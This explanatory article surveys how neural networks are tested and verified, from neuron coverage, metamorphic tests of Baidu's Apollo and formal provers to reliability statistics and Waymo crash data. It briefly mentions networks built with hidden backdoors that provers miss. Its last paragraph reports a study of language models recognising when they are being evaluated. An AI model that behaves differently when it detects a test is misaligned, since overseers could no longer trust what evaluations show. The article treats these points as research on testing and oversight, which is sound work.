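Neuron coverage is attractive because it can lead a tester towards a fault, but in the small network it can reach 100% without revealing the fault. With a threshold of 0, the inputs 0.5 and 2 activate only one of the two hidden neurons. To activate the other, a tester has to try an x above 3, which is close to where the network goes wrong. But x = 3.5 activates both neurons and gives the correct output, 1. In a conventional program, one test on each side of a branch is evidence about the other inputs on that side, because a programmer usually made the distinction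 on purpose. The test at 3.5 lacks this support, because nobody chose 3 as a meaningful ratio for pedestrians.

The DeepXplore tool takes several networks trained for the same task and alters an input by gradient ascent, adjusting the pixels while the parameters stay fixed. The changes are chosen to both make the networks disagree and activate more neurons. Disagreement serves as the oracle, since at least one network must be wrong if their answers conflict. Pei and colleagues found thousands of errors in 15 networks this way, at an average rate of about one a second on a laptop. One self-driving network correctly steered left in a picture, but steered right and into a guard rail when the same picture was slightly darker. The method cannot find errors that all the networks share, such as a shortcut they learned from the same data.

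Those results do not show how much the neuron count contributed, because the tool also searched for disagreement. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, examined coverage more directly. They took two standard attacks, which find small changes to an input that make a network err, and added a term that spreads activity over more neurons. They used the modified attacks to generate 2,095 test suites for eight networks. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the attacks' success, and 33 correlations were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the pictures less natural. Some classes activate more neurons than others, so raising coverage could push the networks' answers towards those classes.

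The measure also depends heavily on the threshold. In the same paper's six-neuron example, coverage falls from 67% to 17% when the threshold rises from 0 to 0.75.

Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that neuron coverage is a poor target for generating tests, not that it is useless. They counted successful attacks as defects, and these may differ from the failures that occur in ordinary use. They also point out that conventional code coverage may be only weakly related to finding faults. But *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared coverage with the number of faults that different sets of test inputs revealed, and also concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection.

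Researchers have proposed many refinements. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) covers several, including one that divides each neuron's range into sections and a version of MC/DC for networks. A later measure, NLC, uses the variance of each neuron's output and how the outputs vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC can fall when testers add tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

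NLC's designers dealt with this by updating the score only when the new value is higher, so the result depends on the order of the tests. In this example, it is 100 if the larger outputs come first and 62.5 if they come last. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a developer cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

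*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested coverage in language models by comparing inputs that caused errors with inputs that merely contained noise. The error-causing inputs raised coverage by only 0.32% more than the noisy ones, which suggests that coverage rose mainly because the inputs were new. Using coverage to guide test generation increased the number of successful attacks by less than 5%. Coverage was better at measuring the diversity of test inputs, which it reflected in 26 of 33 configurations. The models, such as BERT and GPT-2, were far smaller than current ones.

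Neuron activity may therefore be more useful for recognising unfamiliar inputs than for finding errors. Kuwajima and colleagues describe a monitor that records which patterns of active neurons occur in training and detects departures from them when the system is in use. An unfamiliar pattern could prompt the system to hand over to a person or a simpler program, although the system's answer may still be right.

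### Repairing one fault and causing another

If a programmer repairs a module without changing how it interacts with the rest of the program, the other modules normally keep working. Learned systems lack this protection. If a team adds, removes or alters one input, retraining can change the weights on all the other inputs. The same applies to changes in training settings or the choice of data. D. Sculley and colleagues at Google called this entanglement and summarized it as "changing anything changes everything" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015).

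A straight line through the origin shows the effect. Suppose a program predicts y as wx and has learned w = 1 from the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). Its developers discover that the right answer for x = 4 is 8, add this example and fit the line again. The new weight is

w = Σxy / Σx² = 46/30 = 1.53.

The prediction for x = 4 rises from 4 to 6.1, which is closer but still wrong, and the three predictions that were right are now wrong. A large network has enough parameters to fit all four points, but fitting them does not determine its outputs for other inputs, and retraining can also change those outputs.

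An average score can hide such changes. Suppose retraining raises accuracy on 10,000 test pictures from 95% to 95.5%. The new network may have corrected 50 mistakes and made no new ones, or it may have corrected 300 and made 250 new ones. Developers can tell which happened by comparing the answers picture by picture. They can also collect past failures and retest them after every retraining. Teams building conventional software do the same, but they can often limit their checks to the modules that a change could affect, which developers cannot do after retraining a network.

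Entanglement also occurs between components. Sculley and colleagues warn that improving one model can make a larger system worse if the other components have adapted to its errors. In the pedestrian example, fixing the bug that halved every height would have this effect.

Retraining often helps. Pei and colleagues improved networks' accuracy by up to 3% by retraining them on inputs that DeepXplore had found. However, a repair for one kind of failure may not fix another. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that retraining on inputs from gradient-based attacks did not repair the defects that coverage-driven tests had found.

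For *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025), Zohra and Johnson interviewed four academic researchers with experience of maintaining networks. One had built a model that was especially inaccurate on names associated with a particular ethnicity. The researcher found more data sets with many such names and retrained the model. This typical repair changes the data without identifying what in the network caused the errors. Zohra and Johnson conclude that existing tools often reveal a problem but give little help in finding its cause. Four interviews are too few to show how common these problems are.

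### Testing without knowing the right answer

A person often has to judge whether a learned system's outputs are correct, which makes large test sets expensive. Metamorphic testing does not require knowing the right answer, because it checks whether the outputs for related inputs compare as they should. For example, a tester may not know how many results a search engine should return for "red bicycle", but adding "under $200" should not produce results that were missing from the first search. If it does, at least one of the two result lists is wrong, though the tester cannot tell which.

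Metamorphic testing can reveal mistakes that comparing two training runs bit by bit would miss. Karpathy's network was trained on mirrored pictures whose left and right labels had not been swapped. A metamorphic test would mirror a new street picture and check that the network's answer changes from left to right. The faulty network fails because it gives the same answer both times.

Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun, of Wollongong in Australia, applied the method to Apollo, the self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo uses LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. The software first discards points outside the region of interest, the roads and junctions on its map. A neural network then groups the remaining points into obstacles such as cars and pedestrians.

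Let O be the set of obstacles that Apollo detects in one frame of LiDAR data. Zhou and Sun added a few random points outside the region of interest and called the new set of obstacles O′. Extra points far from the road, which might represent dust or sensor noise, should not make an obstacle on the road disappear, so the required relation is

O ⊆ O′.

They used 1,000 real frames in each of three experiments. To keep the check simple, they counted a violation only when the total number of obstacles fell:

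| Random points added to each frame | Frames in which the number of obstacles fell |
|---|---|
| 10 | 27 of 1,000 (2.7%) |
| 100 | 121 of 1,000 (12.1%) |
| 1,000 | 335 of 1,000 (33.5%) |

A frame normally contained more than 100,000 points, so even the largest addition was about 1% of a frame or less. In one frame, a pedestrian disappeared after ten points were added. The check would also have missed any frame in which one obstacle vanished and a false one appeared.

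In a later letter, *A Case Against Mission-Critical Applications of Machine Learning* (2019), Zhou and Sun reported that one of the ten points was enough to cause the failure in 24 of the 27 frames, and two were enough in the other three. The experiment added 10,000 points in total, and they identified 24 that were sufficient on their own, or about one in 400, so the 2.7% failure rate for ten points should not be read as the chance that any single point hides an obstacle. The frames came from Apollo's training data, so unfamiliar scenes could not explain the failures.

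Baidu's team confirmed that such failures could happen and suggested further training on altered data. But the experiment does not show how often a car would fail to react. The sensor produces roughly ten frames a second, so an obstacle missing from one frame might reappear in the next, and Zhou and Sun did not test the parts of Apollo that track objects from frame to frame and combine LiDAR with radar. Some of the obstacles that disappeared may also have been false detections. The test does not locate the fault either. According to Apollo's documentation, the first step should have removed the added points before they reached the network, so the fault could lie in that step, in the network or in how they work together.

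Later work found similar sensitivity in other systems. *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection* (2024) tested five detectors, including one from Apollo, and found that removing only two LiDAR points could noticeably worsen detection. The paper also examined how these errors affect predictions of where the obstacles will move.

David Parnas, a pioneer of software engineering, replied to Zhou and Sun that the danger exists wherever developers do not know exactly what their program will do, which is true of much conventional software as well as neural networks.

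Metamorphic tests can only show that outputs are inconsistent, so a detector that never reports an obstacle passes, because it satisfies O ⊆ O′ in every frame. Testers also have to choose the relations, and a relation can be wrong or incomplete. Researchers testing a simulated drone rotated all the objects around it and expected it to behave as before, but they had not rotated the sun, so in some cases a shadow fell on the landing pad and the drone had trouble landing. This exposed a real weakness in its vision system, though not one the test was designed to find.

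### Proving a property

Tests try some inputs, whereas a proof can cover infinitely many. The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness. For a classifier f and a particular input x̂, it is

∀x: ‖x − x̂‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ class(f(x)) = class(f(x̂)).

In words, if no input number changes by more than ε, the answer stays the same. For a picture, the input numbers are the pixels' brightness values.

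A prover can establish this by calculating the range of values each neuron can take. In the small network, with x̂ = 3.2 and ε = 0.3, x lies between 2.9 and 3.5, so h₁ is at least 1.9 and h₂ is at most 0.5. The output is therefore at least 1.9 − 3 × 0.5 = 0.4. The network reports a pedestrian only when the output is above 0.5, so this calculation doesn't settle the question. The bound is too low because it combines the smallest h₁, which occurs at x = 2.9, with the largest h₂, which occurs at x = 3.5.

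The prover can get a tighter bound by splitting the range in two. Between 2.9 and 3.2 the output is at least 1.9 − 3 × 0.2 = 1.3, and between 3.2 and 3.5 it is at least 2.2 − 3 × 0.5 = 0.7. Both are above 0.5, so the property holds for every x in the range. For x̂ = 3.6 with the same ε, the prover would find a counterexample such as x = 3.9, where the output is 0.2, and so expose the fault that full neuron coverage missed.

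Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, distinguish complete from incomplete verification methods. An incomplete method may stop at a rough bound without deciding, but anything it proves is true. A complete method gives a definite answer if it has enough time, but this can take very long because the number of cases can double with each neuron that might be either active or inactive. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the verification problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, so no known method solves every case quickly.

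Researchers compare provers in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list 25 sets of tasks, with networks of between about 100 and 138 million parameters. Some examples:

| Task | Parameters | Input numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
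| Classifying small pictures (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Generating pictures of a vehicle at a set distance | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 |
| Classifying photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The provers attempted networks of these sizes, but a tool did not necessarily solve every task. Size is also only one source of difficulty. The network with 68 million parameters has just five inputs to vary, and some tasks for the largest network allow changes to only one pixel.

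Provers have established safety properties of the collision-avoidance networks over wide ranges of inputs. For picture classifiers with a few million parameters, the leading tools can often determine whether the answer stays the same for all pictures very close to a given one. Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The two transformers in the competition had only two or three layers and about 60% accuracy on ordinary test pictures. Large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, over a thousand times as many as the largest network in the competition.

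The provers are complicated programs, and they too lack an oracle, because the competition's organisers usually do not know whether a property is true. When two tools disagree, the organisers require a counterexample from the tool that reported a violation and run it through the network. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong result and gains 10 for a right one. But if a tool wrongly reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the organisers may not notice.

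### From the proved property to the wanted behaviour

Local robustness means that an answer stays the same under small changes to the input, even if the answer is wrong. If a detector mistakes a pedestrian for a vehicle, a proof around that picture shows only that it makes the same mistake on nearly identical pictures. In the transformer tasks, ε is 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. A pedestrian who turns sideways or walks into shade changes many pixels by far more than that. Proofs around thousands of training pictures would still not cover most real street scenes.

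Engineers can specify a property over a wider range of inputs when the inputs have a clear meaning. They could require the small network to report a pedestrian for every x between 1.5 and 5, and a prover would find the fault at once. The engineers of the collision-avoidance system could write such rules because their inputs are distances, angles and speeds, not pixels.

The network that a prover examines may also differ from the one in use, which Cordeiro and colleagues call the implementation gap. Many provers treat the parameters and inputs as exact real numbers, but computers round them. Other researchers have found inputs for which the running program violates a property that a prover had proved. They have also built networks with hidden backdoors that a prover cannot detect if it ignores rounding. Developers usually have to convert a network to ONNX, a standard file format, before verifying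 it, and this conversion can introduce errors.

A second gap arises from how programs represent the world as numbers. A network might receive 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes", but engineers often have the prover check every value from 0 to 1 because this is faster. The prover may then report a counterexample at 0.97, an input that can never occur in use.

Finally, people care about the whole system. Cordeiro and colleagues divide the complete proof into three steps:

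1. Prove that the network has a certain mathematical property.
2. Prove that any network with this property behaves as required once other code has converted its inputs and outputs to and from real-world quantities.
3. Prove that any component that behaves in this way makes the whole program safe.

Most tools address only the first step, but some researchers work on systems in which a network controls a physical process, such as a moving vehicle, and compare their tools each year. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers the latest comparison.

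### Better languages for stating properties

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that many of these gaps are problems of programming languages. Most provers accept properties in a simple format called VNN-LIB. A robustness property that takes one line of mathematics can take a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, because engineers have to write a condition for each input. The first version of VNN-LIB could describe only one network at a time, and its rules had no precise mathematical meaning. ONNX has similar weaknesses. When Cordeiro and colleagues checked, its documentation described convolution, one of the most common operations in image networks, in a single vague sentence.

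The competition provides some evidence for their argument. One team needed a property that related a network's output to its input. The format could not express this, so the team added a connection that copied the inputs to the output. Another team wanted to check predictions about a power grid and had to build the equations for electricity flow into the network, because the format had no trigonometric functions. A third replaced a tree of small networks with one large network, so any proof would apply to the large network rather than the tree used in the original application.

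Cordeiro and colleagues want a single language in which developers can write the training program, the network and its required properties. Two existing languages offer part of this. CAISAR can pass one property to many different provers. Vehicle can translate a property into both a query for a prover and a training objective, which reduces the risk that developers train for one property and verify another. It can also connect a proof about a network to a proof about the surrounding program.

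The common format has improved since they wrote. Its developers announced a second version in December 2025, and *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* lists software for reading it in several programming languages. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives its mathematical foundations. A single property can now refer to several networks, to neurons inside a network and to specific number types, such as 32-bit floating point. Specifying the number type makes it explicit whether a proof should account for rounding. Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole definition in Agda, a language for computer-checked proofs, so that tool developers can use it to prove their tools correct.

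The new version does not define what an ONNX file means. Roy and colleagues list what a network format has to define but leave the definitions to the ONNX community. A working group formed in 2024 to write them for a subset of ONNX, but by 2026 it had not announced a release date. A better language also does not provide a specification where none exists.

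## The checks used to validate models, and what test statistics can show

Most teams that train a model cannot prove anything about it or trace its requirements, so they run experiments, starting with some that take seconds. Karpathy describes a sequence of these experiments in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* and advises developers to predict each result beforehand. An unexpected result then points to a mistake in the program or in the developer's understanding of it.

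### Checks from the first loss to the final test

An untrained classifier with ten equally common classes should give each a probability of about 0.1, so its first loss should be about −ln 0.1, or 2.30. A first loss of 6 usually means that the last layer's starting weights are too large, which makes the network confident before it has learned anything. A first loss of 23 could mean that the program sums the losses of ten examples instead of averaging them. The expected loss is different if some classes are more common than others. If a tenth of the objects are pedestrians, developers can set the last layer so that the network starts by giving each object a 0.1 probability of being a pedestrian. The first loss should then be about 0.33, compared with 0.69 for a network that starts at 0.5.

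The developers then train on a single batch of a few examples, perhaps only two. A network with enough parameters should fit them perfectly and bring the loss close to zero. This check can expose a fault that the first loss does not, such as applying softmax twice. Softmax turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities. PyTorch's standard loss for classifiers applies it automatically, and a programmer who does not know this may also apply it beforehand. With ten classes, the first loss is still about 2.30, because softmax keeps nearly equal numbers nearly equal. But the second softmax receives only numbers between 0 and 1. Even if the first gives the right class a 1 and the other nine classes 0s, the second gives the right class a probability of e/(e + 9) = 0.23, so the loss cannot fall below 1.46. Accuracy can still reach 100%, because the right class has the highest probability, so a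 developer who looks only at accuracy will miss the fault.

In another check, Karpathy trains the network with every input set to zero, which shows how well it can do without using the pictures. If 90% of the objects are vehicles, it can reach 90% accuracy by always answering "vehicle", so a detector that scores 91% has learned very little from the pictures. If the training code mistakenly shuffles the pictures and labels separately, a large network can still memorise a small batch and pass the previous check, but on held-out pictures it will do no better than the network trained on blank inputs.

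Karpathy also looks at the data just before they enter the network, and writes that he has lost count of how often this has saved him. This check would expose the mirrored pictures whose labels nobody had swapped, since a developer would see a pedestrian on the right labeled "left".

While debugging, Karpathy fixes the random seed so that the same code gives the same result twice. To compare two designs, developers need several seeds. The scores of D'Amour's image classifiers varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. With that much variation, two equally good designs run once each would differ by at least 0.2 points about 16% of the time. With five runs of each, their averages would differ by that much about once in 600 comparisons. But running more seeds will not reveal a bug that is present in every run.

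In an ablation, developers remove one component, retrain the model and see whether the score falls. If it doesn't, the component may be useless, a bug may have disconnected it, or the retrained model may have compensated for its removal. If two sensors always agree, for example, developers can remove either one and retrain without losing accuracy, even though the original model used both.

Other checks run during training, and *TFCheck* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2019) automates several of them. One follows Léon Bottou's advice that each update should change a parameter by about 1% of its size, not 50% or 0.001%. TFCheck issues a warning when the change is below 0.01% or above 10%. These limits come from experience, and no theory predicts that a run at 11% will fail.

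Developers finish with the held-out test, which they should run only once, and then stress tests, which deliberately make conditions harder. Each stress test covers only a condition that somebody thought of. Examples include the pixelated photographs that revealed differences between D'Amour's classifiers and the random points that Zhou and Sun added to LiDAR frames.

### How many bugs the early checks reach

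Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, measured how much these habits catch. His tool runs 18 checks on a model and one batch of data, including a check of the first loss, and typically takes a second. He planted 17 kinds of silent bug in 191 models of types he had not used while developing the tool. It reported a failure for 78% of the bugs. A program that monitors training for known symptoms caught 48%, and fitting one batch caught 22%. Checking only that one training step runs caught almost none.

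His results for individual bugs, on 103 other models, show why fitting one batch does so badly:

| Planted bug | Caught by fitting one batch | Caught by torchtest2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients contain invalid numbers | 98% | 96% |
| Step size is zero | 89% | 96% |
| One layer is never used | 0% | 96% |
| Model ignores the marks that separate text from padding | 0% | 93% |
| Examples in a batch affect one another | 0% | 65% |
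| Last layer starts with weights 30 times too large | 0% | 0% (76% with warnings) |

The check works when a bug stops the loss from falling. With the others, the network learns the batch anyway.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method. Gwardys counted one-batch fitting as passed if the loss fell by 10% within 100 steps, whereas Karpathy wants the loss to approach zero. A model with a doubled softmax, whose loss starts at 2.30 and can't fall below 1.46, can pass the looser test. Gwardys also chose the bugs and designed checks to catch them, so the 78% figure probably overstates how well his tool works.

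Gwardys examined 18 real silent training errors from the public TrainCheck collection and judged that only three could be caught by any test of a model before training. He could reproduce two of the three, and the tool gave a warning for both. The other 15 were in the surrounding code, such as the software that divides training among GPUs, the compiler or the data loader. He also examined 28 PyTorch cases from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. Thirteen crashed and six were questions rather than bugs, which left nine silent bugs. He judged that three of these could be caught before training, and the tool flagged all three.

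It found a new bug in timm, a popular library of image models. In one model, the prediction for a picture depended on which other pictures were in the same batch, because the code matched information from one picture with parts of another. The bug changed the raw outputs by up to 0.01, compared with their typical size of 0.21, and would not have been visible in the loss curve.

A failed check does not prove a bug either. Some well-known image networks start with a loss two to six times the expected value because of their default settings. Of the 14 unmodified models that failed a check in at least one run, eight had the property the tool reported, though it was sometimes intentional. Five raised false alarms, and one failed because Gwardys had shrunk the model to fit his computer.

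High accuracy at the end of training cannot make up for these gaps. Ben Braiek and Khomh point out in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) that nobody knows what accuracy would indicate a mistake in the training program. The final test can still support precise statements about how often the finished model fails.

### What a clean test run shows

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The probability that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. By convention, testers rule out any p that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The limit is the p for which

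(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the team needs about 47,000 trials in total, with no second failure. The remaining 5% is the chance that a system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass by luck. This differs from the probability that a particular system that passed is worse than the limit, because that probability also depends on how good such systems usually are.

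For a system that fails more often, a test gives an interval. If the measured accuracy is a on n examples, the usual 95% interval is

a ± 1.96 √(a(1 − a)/n).

A measured accuracy of 95% on 1,000 examples is uncertain by 1.35 points either way, which gives an interval of 93.65% to 96.35%. Halving the interval takes four times as many examples. Small groups within the test set have much wider intervals. In the specification that Kuwajima and colleagues proposed, rainy nights make up 10% of the test data. A set of 1,000 pictures would contain 100 of them, and a measured accuracy of 85% on those would be uncertain by 7 points either way.

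This arithmetic is settled, but it holds only if the test conditions match the conditions of use, the trials are independent and the system stays the same.

A test run without failures can be nearly worthless if the test conditions differ from those in use. Suppose a detector fails on one night picture in 1,000 and one daytime picture in a million. If night pictures make up 1% of a 30,000-picture test, the expected number of failures is 0.33, and the detector has a 72% chance of finishing without one. Its developers would then report a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. In a town where 30% of driving happens at night, the real rate would be 3 in 10,000.

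Trials are not independent when they resemble each other. Thirty thousand video frames might come from 1,000 clips of 30 frames each. If the detector nearly always gets either every frame in a clip right or every frame wrong, the test amounts to 1,000 trials, and the limit rises from 0.01% to 0.3%.

The system must also stay the same, because a retrained network can fail where the old one succeeded. Strictly speaking, the count of trials without a failure restarts at zero after each retraining.

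### Failure rates too low to test

The best-known reliability target comes from civil aviation, which allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. By the 3/n rule, showing this by testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. The target is still reasonable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) estimates that even at this failure rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

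In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) analyzed a stricter target of one failure per billion ten-hour flights. A system that exactly met it would run for 10 billion hours on average before failing. Observing that failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. They note that test budgets rarely allow more than ten copies. A single failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

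Butler and Finelli used data from six programs to examine whether engineers could do better by fixing bugs as they appear and projecting the improvement forward. In one program, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. They extended each program's trend until it reached the target and calculated how long it would take to find the last bug that had to be fixed. The estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

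Bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so the ones that remain cause failures less and less often. In tests of a command and control system reported by Littlewood and Strigini, the total running time increased almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated time between failures increased less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

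Butler and Finelli found one kind of system that can avoid the problem: a system that can be tested much faster than it runs in use. If a program makes one decision a day and a tester can run each decision in a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing fall to 1.3 years. The benefit is limited because slow systems usually need longer for each decision, and somebody or something has to determine whether each answer is right. Checking the answers is often the most expensive part of testing a learned system that reads photographs or medical scans.

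Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. They ask what an observer who began with no opinion about a program should believe after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. An observer who wants even odds of a billion more failure-free hours must first observe a billion. Someone who already has good reasons to trust the program can start with more confidence, but most of their final confidence then comes from those reasons. For example, someone who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million must believe before testing that the program has roughly even odds of running that long.

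A good record with earlier products is one possible reason. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula puts its chance of succeeding next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%. That is encouraging for most purposes, but the remaining 8% chance of failure is far above one in a billion, and the formula assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. It also gives a rough idea of how much evidence remains when a team retrains a model with the same method and similar data. The team has some grounds to expect another good model, but it cannot count the previous model's failure-free hours towards the new one. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about ordinary repairs, since a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount and only a long run without failures can rule that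 out.

All of this applies to conventional systems too. Both papers concern programs that people wrote, and Littlewood and Strigini say that the problem affects any sufficiently complex design, including pure hardware. Engineers of conventional systems can sometimes add evidence from simple designs, proofs and small changes to trusted products, but less of each kind of evidence is available for a network with millions of fitted parameters.

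### How far a car must drive

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Real cars will have some fatal crashes, and the company will then have to estimate the death rate. To estimate it to within 20%, the company would need to observe (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so roughly 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show, with the same confidence, that the cars' injury rate is no worse than that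 of human drivers.

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, has now covered roughly the first of these distances. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. It estimates that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or a death over the same distance, while its cars had about three. Even if luck kept that count low and the long-run figure were nine, that would be an 84% reduction. This is strong evidence about serious crashes but much weaker evidence about deaths, which Waymo counts together with serious injuries. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance, too few for a precise comparison.

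The formula's assumptions also need checking here. The cars' software changed over time: *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 Waymo crashes under three software versions between June 2025 and April 2026. The miles also come from particular places. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. The city matters too, since the benchmark for serious crashes is about four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

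Waymo also adjusts for crashes that people never report to the police. It assumes that 32% of crashes with any injury go unreported and raises the human crash rate accordingly. This makes Waymo's rate 82% lower than the human rate, instead of about 74% lower without the correction. Waymo's rate is lower either way, but if the two rates were closer, such an assumption could change the conclusion.

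Different comparisons can also disagree about the same city. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as the exception, but Waymo reports that its injury crashes there are 84% below the human benchmark. Such a disagreement could arise without any arithmetic error if the analysts counted different crashes or compared Waymo with different human drivers.

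### Choices that the formulas leave open

Statistics can turn a test result into a bound on a model's accuracy, but people have to design the test, including how to split the data. A random split estimates accuracy on more patients from the same hospitals, while holding out a whole hospital gives some idea of accuracy at a new one. If a system will read next year's scans, holding out the latest year is usually more sensible than either. The formula for the bound is the same in each case, so it doesn't help in choosing a split.

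Developers also have to choose the threshold at which a score becomes a decision. If missing a pedestrian is 99 times as bad as braking for nothing, a car should brake whenever its detector gives a probability of a pedestrian above 1/(1 + 99) = 0.01, rather than above 0.5, provided that the probabilities are accurate. The figure of 99 depends on someone's judgment of how bad the two mistakes are.

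Stress tests involve the most guesswork. A team may test for fog, glare and dirty lenses because these have caused trouble before, and it must decide how much fog to simulate and how much loss of accuracy to tolerate. It can calculate a confidence interval for a result such as "90% accuracy in heavy fog", but not for its assumption that fog, glare and dirty lenses are the conditions that matter.

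The 95% confidence level is a convention. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes use 50% for components. The required distance without a death drops from 275 million miles at 95% confidence to about 64 million at 50%, and rises to about 420 million at 99%.

### Using the same test set again

The interval of 1.35 points applies to a model that developers chose without looking at the test set. Suppose they train 20 models that are all right 95% of the time, test each on 1,000 examples and keep the one with the highest score. If the models' chance errors are independent, that model will score about 96.3% on average, although it is no better than the rest. Similar models tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

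Reusing a test can do much more damage when each new model depends on earlier scores. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with two possible answers each. Someone who knows nothing about the subject submits many sets of random answers, reverses any set that scores below half, and combines them all by majority vote. The combined answers will score about 60% on this test after 100 submissions and about 79% after 1,000. On new questions, this person will still score about 50%.

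In practice, reusing test sets has often done less damage. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedures to build new test sets for two picture collections that had been reused for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. But the models that did better on the old pictures mostly did better on the new ones too, and by a larger margin. If reuse had caused the drop, the most heavily tuned models would be expected to lose the most. The researchers concluded that the new pictures were probably slightly harder. The old test sets were therefore still useful for ranking models, though their scores overstated accuracy on pictures that people would consider equivalent.

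Commercial rankings give companies stronger reasons to select the version that scores best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes, and found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and the chance errors in their scores were independent, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high on average.

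### Benchmarks and models that recognise tests

A benchmark can have a fresh test set and a narrow confidence interval and still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Many of the benchmarks were meant to measure something like reasoning or safety but lacked a clear or agreed definition of it, and only about 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models.

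Qwen's score on MATH-500 reflected both mathematical ability and memory of the questions. Adding more leaked questions would have narrowed the confidence interval around the score without separating the two.

Testing a capable language model can change the behaviour being measured. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 data sets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. These results do not show that models recognise tests without being asked, or that they behave differently when they do.

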